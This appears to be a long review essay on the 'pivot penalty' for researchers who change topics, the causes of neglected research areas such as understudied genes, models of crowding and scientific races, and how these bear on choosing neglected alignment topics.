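P = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

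Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of squares.

Suppose an author's earlier papers made 30 references to journal X and 40 to journal Y, and the new paper makes four to Y and three to Z. Only Y appears in both lists, so a · b is 40 × 4 = 160. The lengths |a| and |b| are 50 and 5, so the similarity is 160/250 = 0.64 and the pivot size is 0.36. The pivot size would be 0 if the new paper cited only X and Y, in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cited neither. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' pivot sizes.

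Hill and colleagues give three researchers who published covid papers in 2020 as examples. One had studied viruses in bats and camels, including a coronavirus, and scores 0.18. Another had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines and scores 0.51. The third had published on crime statistics and scores 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic. They call this a large jump from unrelated topics, yet one of the three earlier papers they list for this researcher is about viral processes on networks. Because the score depends on journals, it can exaggerate how much a researcher had to learn.

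### How large the penalty is

Across 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, the hit rate falls from 7.4% for the smallest pivots to 2.2% for the largest. Average citations fall from about 30% above the norm for the field and year to about 55% below it.

Part of this gap exists because the people who make small pivots differ from those who make large ones. Among papers by the same person, the hit rate is about 2.1 percentage points above the 5% baseline for the smallest pivots and about 1.8 points below it for the largest, so the gap narrows from 5.2 points to 3.9.

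Large pivots were also less likely to produce highly cited papers, so the data don't support making them as a gamble on a rare, large success. Papers in the lowest tenth by pivot size were three to seven times as likely as those in the highest tenth to pass citation thresholds between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, and the gap was wider at the higher thresholds.

Large pivots are also harder to publish. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015–2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots became published papers within five years, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest. If the 2.2% hit rate applies to the two-thirds that succeed, the rate for all attempts is about 1.5%. (Hill and colleagues describe this as a two-thirds drop, but their own formula gives one-third.)

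The penalty appears in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and in most of them it has grown over time. Three of the ten exceptions are small areas of computing, where the measure may fail because publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. Computer scientists often publish in these proceedings, so someone who never changes subject can seem to pivot every year. Larger computing fields show the penalty, but its size is less certain there and in AI alignment.

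Researchers who change topic usually make less than a complete pivot. Hill and colleagues sort research into 22 broad fields and find that when researchers enter a new one, their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7. They estimate that this increase lowers the chance of a hit by about 2 percentage points, or 40%. A researcher who moves between two alignment topics would probably keep citing many of the same sources, so we should expect a smaller loss.

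The penalty applies whenever researchers leave familiar work, whether the new topic is crowded or neglected, so it isn't a reason for someone who has already decided to move to prefer one kind of topic over the other.

### Why do large pivots do worse?

One possible explanation for the penalty is that readers in the new area don't know the author. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal. In this sample, moving from a pivot size of 0 to 1 lowered the hit rate by 4.1 points when they compared each person's papers across all journals, and by 3.1 points within a single journal. About three-quarters of the penalty remained, so reputation is unlikely to explain all of it. However, a journal like *PLOS ONE* has many separate audiences, and an author may be well known to only one of them.

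Career stage doesn't explain the penalty either. In a simple regression on papers from 2010, the penalty was slightly larger for more experienced researchers. Hill and colleagues also compared each person's own papers, using only people who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. In that analysis, the estimated penalty was larger for newer researchers, at 5.0 points for people one to three years into their careers and 3.1 points for those with ten or more years. These estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference between the groups, but both analyses found a penalty at every career stage.

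Pivots also tend to lack the mix of ideas that Uzzi and colleagues associated with hits, since they contain more atypical combinations than other papers but have less of a conventional base. However, among papers in the middle half of the range for conventionality, Hill and colleagues found that adjusting for both conventionality and atypical combinations reduced the penalty only from 10.1 to 9.8 points.

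Citations from other scientists might undervalue pivots that have practical uses, so Hill and colleagues also looked at patents. Patents were less likely to cite papers with large pivots. Inventors who pivoted in their patents had a lower hit rate too, and their patents were worth less, as estimated from the company's share price on the day the patents were granted. These measures cover only uses that somebody patents.

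Researchers who pivot may differ from those who don't in ways that these comparisons miss. For instance, their old line of work may have stopped producing results. Hill and colleagues therefore studied 13,455 retractions, which can push people out of an area. They followed 164,988 researchers who had cited a paper before its retraction but hadn't written it, and compared them with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot size rose by 0.025 relative to the second group's, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper more than once, pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

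This is good evidence that researchers do worse after such a shock, but weaker evidence that pivoting is the reason. If the pivots caused the entire decline, moving from a pivot size of 0 to 1 would mean a drop of 16 to 19 percentage points, several times the drop suggested by comparing papers by the same person. A retraction probably hurts these researchers in other ways. It casts doubt on work they have already begun, and it may drive away colleagues who would have cited them.

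A smaller test has the same problem, but more severely. Hill and colleagues studied 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited psychology papers that later failed to replicate. The researchers' pivot size rose by only 0.014, while their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. Attributing the whole fall to pivoting implies that a complete pivot lowers the hit rate by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, so chance may account for some of this.

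### Pivoting to covid

Covid pulled researchers into a new area instead of pushing them out of an old one. Demand for the research was enormous, and covid papers from 2020 were cited far more than other papers. If pivots normally do badly because few people want the results, the pivot penalty should have disappeared for covid research.

Hill and colleagues studied about 95,500 covid papers from 2020 and found that, overall, the further researchers had moved from their earlier work, the worse their papers did. The papers had had little time to collect citations, so the team scored each one by how often its journal had published highly cited papers in the past. The covid researchers had taken sensible steps to make up for their inexperience, with an average of 1.5 more authors per paper than was typical in their fields, many of whom had never worked together before. But the pattern held in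 small and large teams, with and without new collaborators, and with and without a grant.

Larger pivots did worse in only 59.5% of fields among covid papers, compared with 89.5% among 2020 papers on other subjects. Some of the difference is probably noise, since a field needed only 20 covid papers to count, but demand for covid research may have protected newcomers in some fields. The measure is based on where a paper appeared, so it can't show whether readers later valued a newcomer's covid paper more or less than others in the same journal.

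### What outside reviewers thought

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, commissioned one review of an earlier draft of the paper. Kao and Reinstein report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025) that the evaluator praised the draft's data and broad scope but thought it neglected the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that rewards might arrive late or that journals' preferences might have changed, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure pivots.

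Hill and colleagues have reasonable answers to two of these points. The penalty is similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, and it remains when they sort references into 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals. They could still miss a benefit that takes more than ten years to appear.

The concern about neglected benefits is harder to dismiss. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) reports one such benefit among American scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China and later struggled to get funding. Those who changed topics had lower citation impact but lost less funding. A pivot may also benefit a researcher's later papers. Hill and colleagues compare each paper with the author's previous three years of work, so somebody who moves to a new area and stays there soon stops counting as a pivoter. Their results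 are therefore much better evidence about entering an area than about a career there.

*Nature*, which published the paper, responded with an editorial calling for more encouragement for researchers who explore new fields, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. Such encouragement would help if readers and reviewers underrate good work by newcomers. If newcomers' early papers are weaker because they are still learning the subject, time and training would help more than extra credit for pivoting. The same-journal test suggests that the second explanation matters, but it can't show how much.

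### When a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied newcomers by looking at the areas they entered. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61, and examined what happened to their subfields afterward.

The subfields are very small, averaging 76 papers each when the star died. Azoulay and colleagues built each of the 3,076 subfields around one paper from a star's last five years, using an algorithm to find other papers with similar titles, abstracts and keywords. They used only papers on which the star was the last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields in the same way around papers by stars who were still alive. They matched these papers to the originals by journal,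 year, number of authors and citations, and by the star's age. For example, Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, published a paper on spore formation in yeast in *Science* in 1998, and one of its matches was a paper on hepatitis C in the same journal that year.

They then compared how output changed in the two groups after the death, leaving out the star's own papers. Output by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while output by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Overall output rose by 5.2%, but this is not clearly distinguishable from no change.

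The additional papers by people who had never worked with the star were mostly well cited:

| Citation rank among biomedical papers from the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The percentage increases for the top groups are large, but they start from a low base. Non-collaborators published a little over three papers a year in the average subfield, so a rise of 8.6% is about one extra paper every three or four years. Some of the gain may also come from readers citing other people's work in place of papers the star would have written.

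Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent sources and on sources from outside the subfield. The number of papers citing nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number citing at least one paper from it did not grow. The new papers did not overturn existing work, as far as the disruption index can measure.

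### What had kept the newcomers out?

Few of the stars held formal positions that would have let them block outsiders by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. In support of this, entry rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and by only about 4% after the deaths of the others.

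The people around the star also seem to have affected how much non-collaborators published. Output by non-collaborators rose by 22% in subfields whose papers were less alike, compared with 7% where papers were more alike. It rose by 14% where few of the star's co-authors sat on grant panels, but showed no clear increase where more of them did.

This part of the study is less certain than the main result. Azoulay and colleagues warn that these comparisons are correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance. Formal positions are also an incomplete measure of control, because a star who never edits a journal can still review manuscripts anonymously or advise editors privately.

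The newcomers did not publish more papers in total, but wrote more in the dead star scientist's subfields and less elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues say the overall benefit to science is uncertain because nobody knows what the abandoned work would have produced.

### Why both findings can hold

Hill and colleagues measure how researchers do on average when they move away from their earlier work, while Azoulay and colleagues measure what happens to a subfield when an obstacle disappears. Newcomers can do worse than usual in general but well at such a moment, because people who had good ideas but stayed away now have a reason to enter. Azoulay and colleagues also don't compare each newcomer's papers with that person's earlier work. A scientist who often writes highly cited papers could write another in a new subfield and still do slightly worse than usual.

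The two studies also define an outsider differently. Half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no papers, so even the star could look like a newcomer when moving between them. A researcher from a neighbouring subfield may cite almost the same journals as before, which Hill and colleagues would score as a small pivot. Many of the successful outsiders may therefore already have had most of the expertise they needed. The same could be true of the researchers whom Shi and Evans found writing surprising papers outside their own field.

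The reason a topic is neglected matters to anyone considering working on it. The subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied had attracted some of the best scientists in the world, and outsiders already had ideas for them. A topic may instead have few researchers because nobody has found a productive way to work on it, and the study is not evidence that newcomers would do well there. The study also covered only the life sciences. Azoulay and colleagues expect entry to be easier in fields where people work alone or in very small groups, and harder where research needs expensive shared equipment.

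### Switching areas and starting in one

The pivot penalty measured by Hill and colleagues doesn't cover people who begin their careers on a neglected topic rather than switching to one. The study includes only researchers with at least five papers, and calculating a pivot requires earlier work, which a student writing a first paper doesn't have.

Azoulay and colleagues don't fill this gap. Only about 1% of the papers in the subfields they studied came from first-time authors, and most of the growth came from established scientists. But they could identify only US medical faculty and recipients of federal health grants, and they classified each joint paper by the identified author with the most experience in the subfield. A student's first paper with an experienced supervisor would therefore not count as the work of a new scientist.

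The closest evidence on researchers who are just starting out comes from *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), which covers applicants to PhD programmes. Applicants who switched disciplines were less likely to be admitted. Switchers who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional research. Because they had little reputation or network to lose, their disadvantage must partly come from something else, such as missing training. Admissions committees' doubts about applicants' fit may also contribute.

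These students changed discipline, which is a bigger step than choosing a neglected topic within their own. A computer science student who starts on an unpopular alignment topic can still use their training and has no earlier research programme to abandon. Finding someone to recommend them may be the harder problem. The admissions penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline, and a neglected topic has few researchers who could write one.

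## Why do scientists crowd into some topics and neglect others?

A topic may have few researchers because it is unpromising, because it is hard to start on, or because researchers are rewarded less than the work is worth. Only the third reason clearly favours moving into the topic. If a topic is unpromising, people are right to avoid it. If it is hard to start on, a newcomer needs something that earlier researchers lacked, such as a new instrument or dataset.

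We can't tell these reasons apart by counting papers. Human genes are an unusually good test case because biologists have a nearly complete list of them, including the ones nobody has studied. Biologists also have some measures of a gene's importance that don't depend on how many people work on it.

### The genes that biologists skip

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used 430 chemical, physical and biological features of human genes to predict how many papers had been published on each of 12,948 genes. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, and just 15 features gave 0.61. Those features include the length of the gene, how much of its product cells make, and how badly mutations in it affect people or cells.

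Biologists had long suspected that such features affect how easy a gene is to study. Older methods detect an abundant protein far more easily than a scarce one, so many genes were probably neglected at first because they were hard to work on.

Scientists still favor the genes that older methods made easy to study. The 16% of genes that they had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Yet experiments that measure thousands of genes at once have produced data on obscure genes too. About 27% of genes have never had a full publication, but for 83% of these, Stoeger and colleagues found data that could guide an experiment. Although a laboratory may also need antibodies or a suitable animal to work with, the original technical obstacle has shrunk much more than the neglect has.

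Attention follows medical importance to some extent. The most-studied genes are three to five times as likely as the least-studied to be sensitive to damaging mutations, or to turn up in genome-wide searches for genes linked to human traits. But they receive 13 times as much attention. By these figures, the least-studied genes include roughly 2.6 to 4.3 times as many important genes per paper.

That ratio counts important genes without measuring how important each one is, and a few of the famous genes may deserve enormous attention. It is also an average, so it doesn't show what one more paper would add.

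Funding is another sign of the mismatch. A gene's features and the history of research on its animal counterparts predicted its funding from the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70. The gene's known links to diseases alone gave a correlation of only 0.43, and adding them to the other information raised the correlation from 0.70 to just 0.73. The 0.43 looks low because scientists find disease links partly by studying genes, so one would expect well-funded genes to have more of them.

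For example, the gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody followed up on it until shortly before the 2018 study. Researchers then found that it helps keep the junctions between cells stable.

Later studies looked for the stage at which scientists drop such genes. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* found that genome-wide experiments often identify understudied genes, but researchers turn to better-known ones when they summarise and write up their results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that, early in the pandemic, genes that genome-wide data had linked to the disease received little attention unless scientists had already studied them for other reasons. It was too early to know how much each gene mattered.

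An author may drop an unfamiliar gene because readers and reviewers prefer familiar ones, or because there are no earlier papers to help explain the result. In the second case, past neglect has made the gene hard to study. Stoeger and colleagues warn that choosing genes only because they are little studied may not be very informative and could put junior scientists' careers at risk. The imbalance persists even in US grants meant for exploratory research, where 5% of genes account for half of the resulting publications.

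The genetic association was the reason to work on C1orf106, and the lack of papers only meant that the opportunity was still open. A researcher considering a neglected alignment topic needs similar evidence of its value, independent of how many papers have been published on it.

### Safe choices in chemistry

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) asked whether scientists' choices add up to an efficient search. As in Foster and colleagues' earlier work, they treated knowledge as a network of linked chemicals that experiments gradually uncover. They compared the choices recorded in millions of biomedical articles published over 30 years with other ways of choosing experiments.

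Scientists mostly kept to well-studied chemicals. A more efficient strategy would be to test links more often between chemicals that are far apart in the known network. Those experiments are more likely to fail. *Evolution of semantic networks in biomedical texts* (2018), a later paper that discusses the model, notes that the conservative strategy suits a career that depends on steady output.

A scientist who needs three papers for a promotion has good reason to test a chemical's tenth plausible relationship instead of a distant one that will probably yield nothing. If everyone does this, large parts of the network of chemical relationships stay unexplored, even though no individual has made a mistake. Foster and colleagues found that the mix of research strategies barely changed while chemical knowledge grew dramatically.

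But efficiency here means uncovering the network with less effort, which doesn't necessarily lead to the most useful treatments. Some gaps also exist for good reasons. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that scientists connect only a small percentage of the available facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and do so faster when the facts are close together in the citation network. Its explanations for the missing connections include a lack of resources, a lack of interest, and the possibility that many combinations don't work.

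Drug developers are cautious too. A model in *The clinical trials puzzle* reproduces the pattern of drug trials only if developers prefer proteins that others have already targeted. Under that strategy they test about 21 new targets a year. Some of this caution may be sensible, since earlier trials show whether a target is safe to interfere with.

### Why too many people join a hot topic

Crowding can occur without career pressure. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that it can happen even when everyone knows what each problem is worth and the reward for solving it equals its value to society.

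Their simplest case has two researchers and two problems, a hot one worth H and a quiet one worth L. One researcher solves a given problem with probability p. Two working on the same problem solve it with probability q, which is less than 2p because they partly duplicate each other's work. If they solve it, each expects half of the reward.

Society does best with both on the hot problem if

(q − p)H ≥ pL

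The left side is what a second researcher adds to the hot problem, and the right side is what that person would achieve on the quiet one. But the researcher compares personal rewards, and will join the hot problem if

qH/2 ≥ pL

Because q is less than 2p, q/2 is larger than q − p. This makes the second condition easier to meet, so some people join the hot problem when they would do more good elsewhere.

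Suppose the hot problem is worth 10, the quiet one is worth 6, and each researcher has an independent 50% chance of solving the problem they choose. If two researchers split up, the expected value is 5 + 3 = 8. If both choose the hot problem, there is a 75% chance that at least one solves it, so the expected value is 7.5. Yet the second researcher expects a reward of 3.75 (half of 7.5) from the hot problem and only 3 from the quiet one. Only 2.5 of that 3.75 is new value, and the other 1.25 comes out of the first researcher's expected reward.

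With these odds, the second researcher wrongly joins the crowd if the hot problem is worth between 1.33 and 2 times as much as the quiet one. If it is worth more than twice as much, joining is right. The model therefore supports a limited shift toward quieter topics.

Competition also wastes effort over time in two ways. A valuable problem that goes unsolved this year can still be solved next year, but competing researchers ignore this and rush to solve it now. And when one team succeeds, everyone else working on the problem has to spend effort moving to another, so larger crowds waste more.

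Nobody has measured how much value is lost to crowding in a real field, and estimates from models depend heavily on their assumptions. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's two-period example, with problems worth 3 and 1, p = 3/8 and q = 1/2, splitting up at first gives a total of about 2.55, compared with 2.5 for crowding, a difference of 2%. In a larger model in which nobody switches problems, the best allocation is worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. When researchers keep moving and new problems keep arriving, the competitive outcome is worth 17% to 28% of the best possible, according to a rough calculation based on estimates of patent values.

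A problem can also be popular because it is easy. If two problems are equally valuable, too many researchers choose the easier one, so topics that are hard to start on may be more neglected than they should be. Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus reach a related conclusion in an abstract reproduced by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017). In their model, competing firms race towards easy projects and do not capture the full value of what they invent.

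But crowding isn't always wasteful. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work and can switch problems without losing time or effort, the best plan is for everyone to work on the most valuable problem until it is solved, then move to the next. A crowded topic whose researchers share early results and divide up the work may be closer to this case than to a patent race.

### Can the pursuit of credit spread people out?

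Some philosophers have defended competition for credit because it can reduce crowding. Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that scientists who want glory can do better as a group than scientists who want only the truth. If everyone agrees on the most promising approach and works on it, nobody tries the alternatives, one of which may be right. A scientist who wants the prize may choose a less promising approach because fewer rivals are pursuing it. Michael Strevens later defended the priority rule, under which the first discoverer gets the credit, on similar grounds.

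This is compatible with Hopenhayn and Squintani's result. Suppose the quiet problem in the example above is worth 8 instead of 6. Two researchers who each chose the most valuable problem would both take the hot one, for a total of 7.5. Two who wanted credit would split up, for a total of 9, because working alone on the quiet problem is now worth 4 to a researcher and sharing the hot one is worth only 3.75. So competition for credit can spread researchers better than having everyone choose the most valuable problem, but it still puts too many on that problem when the quiet one is worth 6.

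Someone who cared only about the value they added would do better than either pair, because they would compare 2.5 with 3 or 4 and choose the quiet problem both times. The neglectedness argument is most convincing here, but it requires knowing what each problem is worth and how likely people are to solve it.

Kitcher's and Strevens's models also assume that scientists can estimate how much they would add to a project and what they would get for it. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg have criticised both models. Weisberg describes an alternative on the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* page. In it, research approaches are points on a landscape, and the height of each point is its scientific payoff. Scientists learn the heights only by exploring, so an empty region could have a high payoff that nobody has found, or a low one.

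Glory-seekers might also cut corners. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, a forum post on Kitcher's argument, raises the possibility that they would publish fraudulent results. There is better evidence that they hurry, which is a milder problem.

### What racing does to the work

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These biologists deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and objective measures of how well the structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used these measures to separate the quality of the work from the importance of the protein, which citation counts usually combine.

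They predicted how many citations each structure would attract from characteristics such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of this predicted interest with structures at the 10th:

- The high-interest structures were over 60% more likely to be in a race between teams, up from about 6%.
- Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years.
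- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein adjusted for the proteins' size and complexity, in case important proteins are harder to solve, and the results changed very little. When they compared projects run by the same senior scientist, the quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically clear.

A better check uses publicly funded groups whose job is to deposit a wide variety of protein structures. Only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, so they have less reason to race. The quality of their structures fell less steeply on high-interest proteins than other groups' did, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the whole decline. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Researchers expected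 to work faster and do fewer quality checks when they thought they had rivals.

Competition brought important results a little sooner, but at lower quality. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, based on $120,000 per structure.

### How much does a scooped team lose?

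*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) identified 1,611 races in the archive. It counted a race only if the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's became public, so the loser had finished without seeing the rival result.

Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the papers that beat them, or 44% of each pair's total. They were also nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers appeared, and within the same journal the gap was only 4%. Scooped scientists' later work also received 20% fewer citations, and novices' later work received 34% fewer.

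The outcome of a race isn't fully random. About 28% of winning teams came from top-50 universities, compared with 22% of losing teams. Hill and Stein adjust for such differences, and the two sides' structures were of almost equal quality, so reputation probably explains little of the average penalty for losing. Reputation does affect how credit is split in a particular race. A prestigious laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the pair's citations, compared with only 46% for an obscure laboratory that beat a prestigious one.

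Losing a race is therefore far from losing everything, but scientists expect it to be much worse than it is. In a survey, structural biologists estimated the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, compared with 3% in the data, and the citation penalty at 59%, compared with 21%. This exaggerated fear might keep some people off hot topics, offsetting part of the over-entry that Hopenhayn and Squintani predict.

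Giving the loser more credit wouldn't necessarily reduce crowding. If two equally matched teams share a fixed amount of credit, each can expect half of it, whether the winner takes 100% or 56%. A smaller penalty for losing gives teams less reason to rush, but it also makes entering the race less risky.

### What a rival means for counterfactual impact

One of the races involved a protein complex that helps break down toxins. A team at the University of California, Irvine, released its structure on 19 June 2013 and published in *Science*. A team at Leiden University released its own on 21 August, and described the position of the two proteins in the rival structure as "essentially identical with ours". Over five years, the Irvine paper received 52 citations and the Leiden paper received 39.

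Without the Irvine team, biologists would have had essentially the same result two months later. If such a structure is useful for ten years before something better replaces it, getting it two months earlier adds less than 2% to its total usefulness. The Leiden team used a different combination of methods, so its paper also served as an independent check.

This calculation uses hindsight. At the start of a race, nobody knows which team will finish, so a second team also raises the chance of a solution, from 50% to 75% in the two-problem example. A second team helps most when success is uncertain and the teams try different approaches, and least when a capable rival has nearly finished.

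Teams that learn of a rival earlier can also change course. Hill and Stein found that scientists who were scooped after collecting their data but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams scooped later. These scientists also tended to add further structures and write more about what the protein does, so some of their effort went into work that the winner hadn't done.

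Even when a team has no visible rival, its discovery may not depend on that team. Only about 5% of the projects in the archive were in one of these late races, but somebody else might have solved many of the other 95% a year or two later. A crowd lowers the chance that a discovery depends on any one team, but it is also a sign that other scientists think the discovery is worth making. Structures in races averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

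### AI tools and topics with plenty of data

AI tools may add to crowding by making some topics much easier to work on than others. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, and it found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

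Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led research projects 1.37 years sooner. The advantage in output and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish that AI caused it. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may have adopted the tools first.

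The AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. To measure this, the team converted each title and abstract into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. They drew equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers, and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its furthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, and the range was narrower in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers citing the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. The University of Chicago, where one author works, calls this "lonely crowds", meaning that many people work on a popular topic but take little notice of each other's work.

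Hao and colleagues favour the availability of data as the explanation. AI use was more common where data were abundant, but almost unrelated to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. A scientist with a large dataset can apply an existing tool and show an improvement on a recognised benchmark, but would first have to collect data to work on a topic that has little.

The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, and it doesn't mean that science overall now covers 4.63% fewer topics. AI papers were less than 1% of the total, so they could narrow science as a whole only slightly unless they also led other researchers to the same topics. Papers that share a method tend to share vocabulary, which could make them appear closer together even if their subjects were just as varied. Comparing AI with another method that spread quickly, such as gene sequencing, would help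 show whether the effect is specific to AI. Most of the evidence comes from older machine learning, and the results for large language models are preliminary.

Still, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests two reasons why a topic without data may be neglected. The work is hard to start, and people who do the slow work of collecting data may publish less than colleagues who apply AI to existing data. An alignment topic with no dataset or benchmark could be neglected for the same reasons. It would be most promising for someone who can build the dataset and whose position allows them to publish little while doing so.

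## How much more does one researcher add in a small field?

Researchers who crowd onto one problem duplicate some of each other's work, but that doesn't tell us how much more any of them would have added on a quieter topic. In effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, people usually approach this through three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours multiplies them to get marginal impact:

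(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

The brackets are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Everything in the middle cancels, so the equation holds for any problem that somebody already works on. (If nobody does, one person is an infinite percentage increase and the equation breaks down.)

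One more person is a 10% increase in a field of 10 people and a 0.1% increase in a field of 1,000. On neglectedness alone, the smaller field has a 100-to-1 advantage, whatever the fields are about. But tractability may also change with size. If a 1% increase in resources solves more of the problem in the large field, that difference cancels some or all of the small field's advantage.

### Three curves for the same two fields

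Suppose both fields work on equally valuable problems and have the same returns curve, which gives total output for N people. A newcomer's contribution is the slope of that curve at the field's current size.

If output is proportional to N^0.75, where N is the number of researchers, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 68%. The slope is then proportional to N^(−0.25), so a newcomer adds 100^0.25, or about 3.2, times as much in a field of 10 as in a field of 1,000. If output is instead proportional to log N, the slope is proportional to 1/N, and a newcomer adds about 100 times as much in the smaller field.

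Returns can also rise before they fall. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* describes this pattern for organisations, which may become more efficient as they grow to some threshold and less efficient beyond it. As an invented example, suppose N researchers solve a share of the problem equal to N²/(N² + 500²), so that 500 people would solve half of it. A newcomer would then add about four times as much in a field of 1,000 as in a field of 10.

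| Returns curve | Small field's advantage in neglectedness | Large field's advantage in tractability | Newcomer's impact in the small field, relative to the large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^0.75 | 100 | 32 | 3.2 |
| log N | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Rising, then falling | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |

Anyone who gives two fields the same tractability score and then prefers the smaller one has assumed the logarithmic curve, perhaps without noticing. The last row is also sensitive to how many people it would take to solve half of the problem. If it took 100 instead of 500, the same kind of curve would give the small field a hundredfold advantage. Knowing that returns rise at first is therefore of little use without some idea of the field size at which they start to fall.

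### Harder ideas or too many researchers?

Economists have studied something close to this curve by measuring research productivity, the amount of progress per researcher. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided the yearly growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college graduates, which gives less weight to lower-paid and presumably less able researchers.

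Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors per computer chip about every two years. Keeping that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give factors from 8 to 26. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s for the US economy as a whole.

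These figures depend on treating an idea as a percentage improvement. Bloom and colleagues concede that it would be more accurate to ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, and the OECD notes that many people frame the question differently. In absolute terms, output per researcher rose. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each was adding about 160,000 times as many transistors by the end. Whether returns per researcher fell or rose therefore depends on whether a chip's value is proportional to its transistor count or to the logarithm of that count.

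Even on their definition, falling productivity has two possible causes, which one can separate by writing

growth rate = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers working now, A is the level the technology has already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as the technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much progress increases when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they make less than twice as much because they get in one another's way.

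The two causes have different implications for somebody choosing a topic. Ten people working on one topic for 50 years put in 500 person-years, the same as 1,000 people working on another for six months. A newcomer has no advantage on the topic with ten people if returns fall because earlier researchers have made the easy discoveries, but could have a large one if returns fall because people duplicate each other's work.

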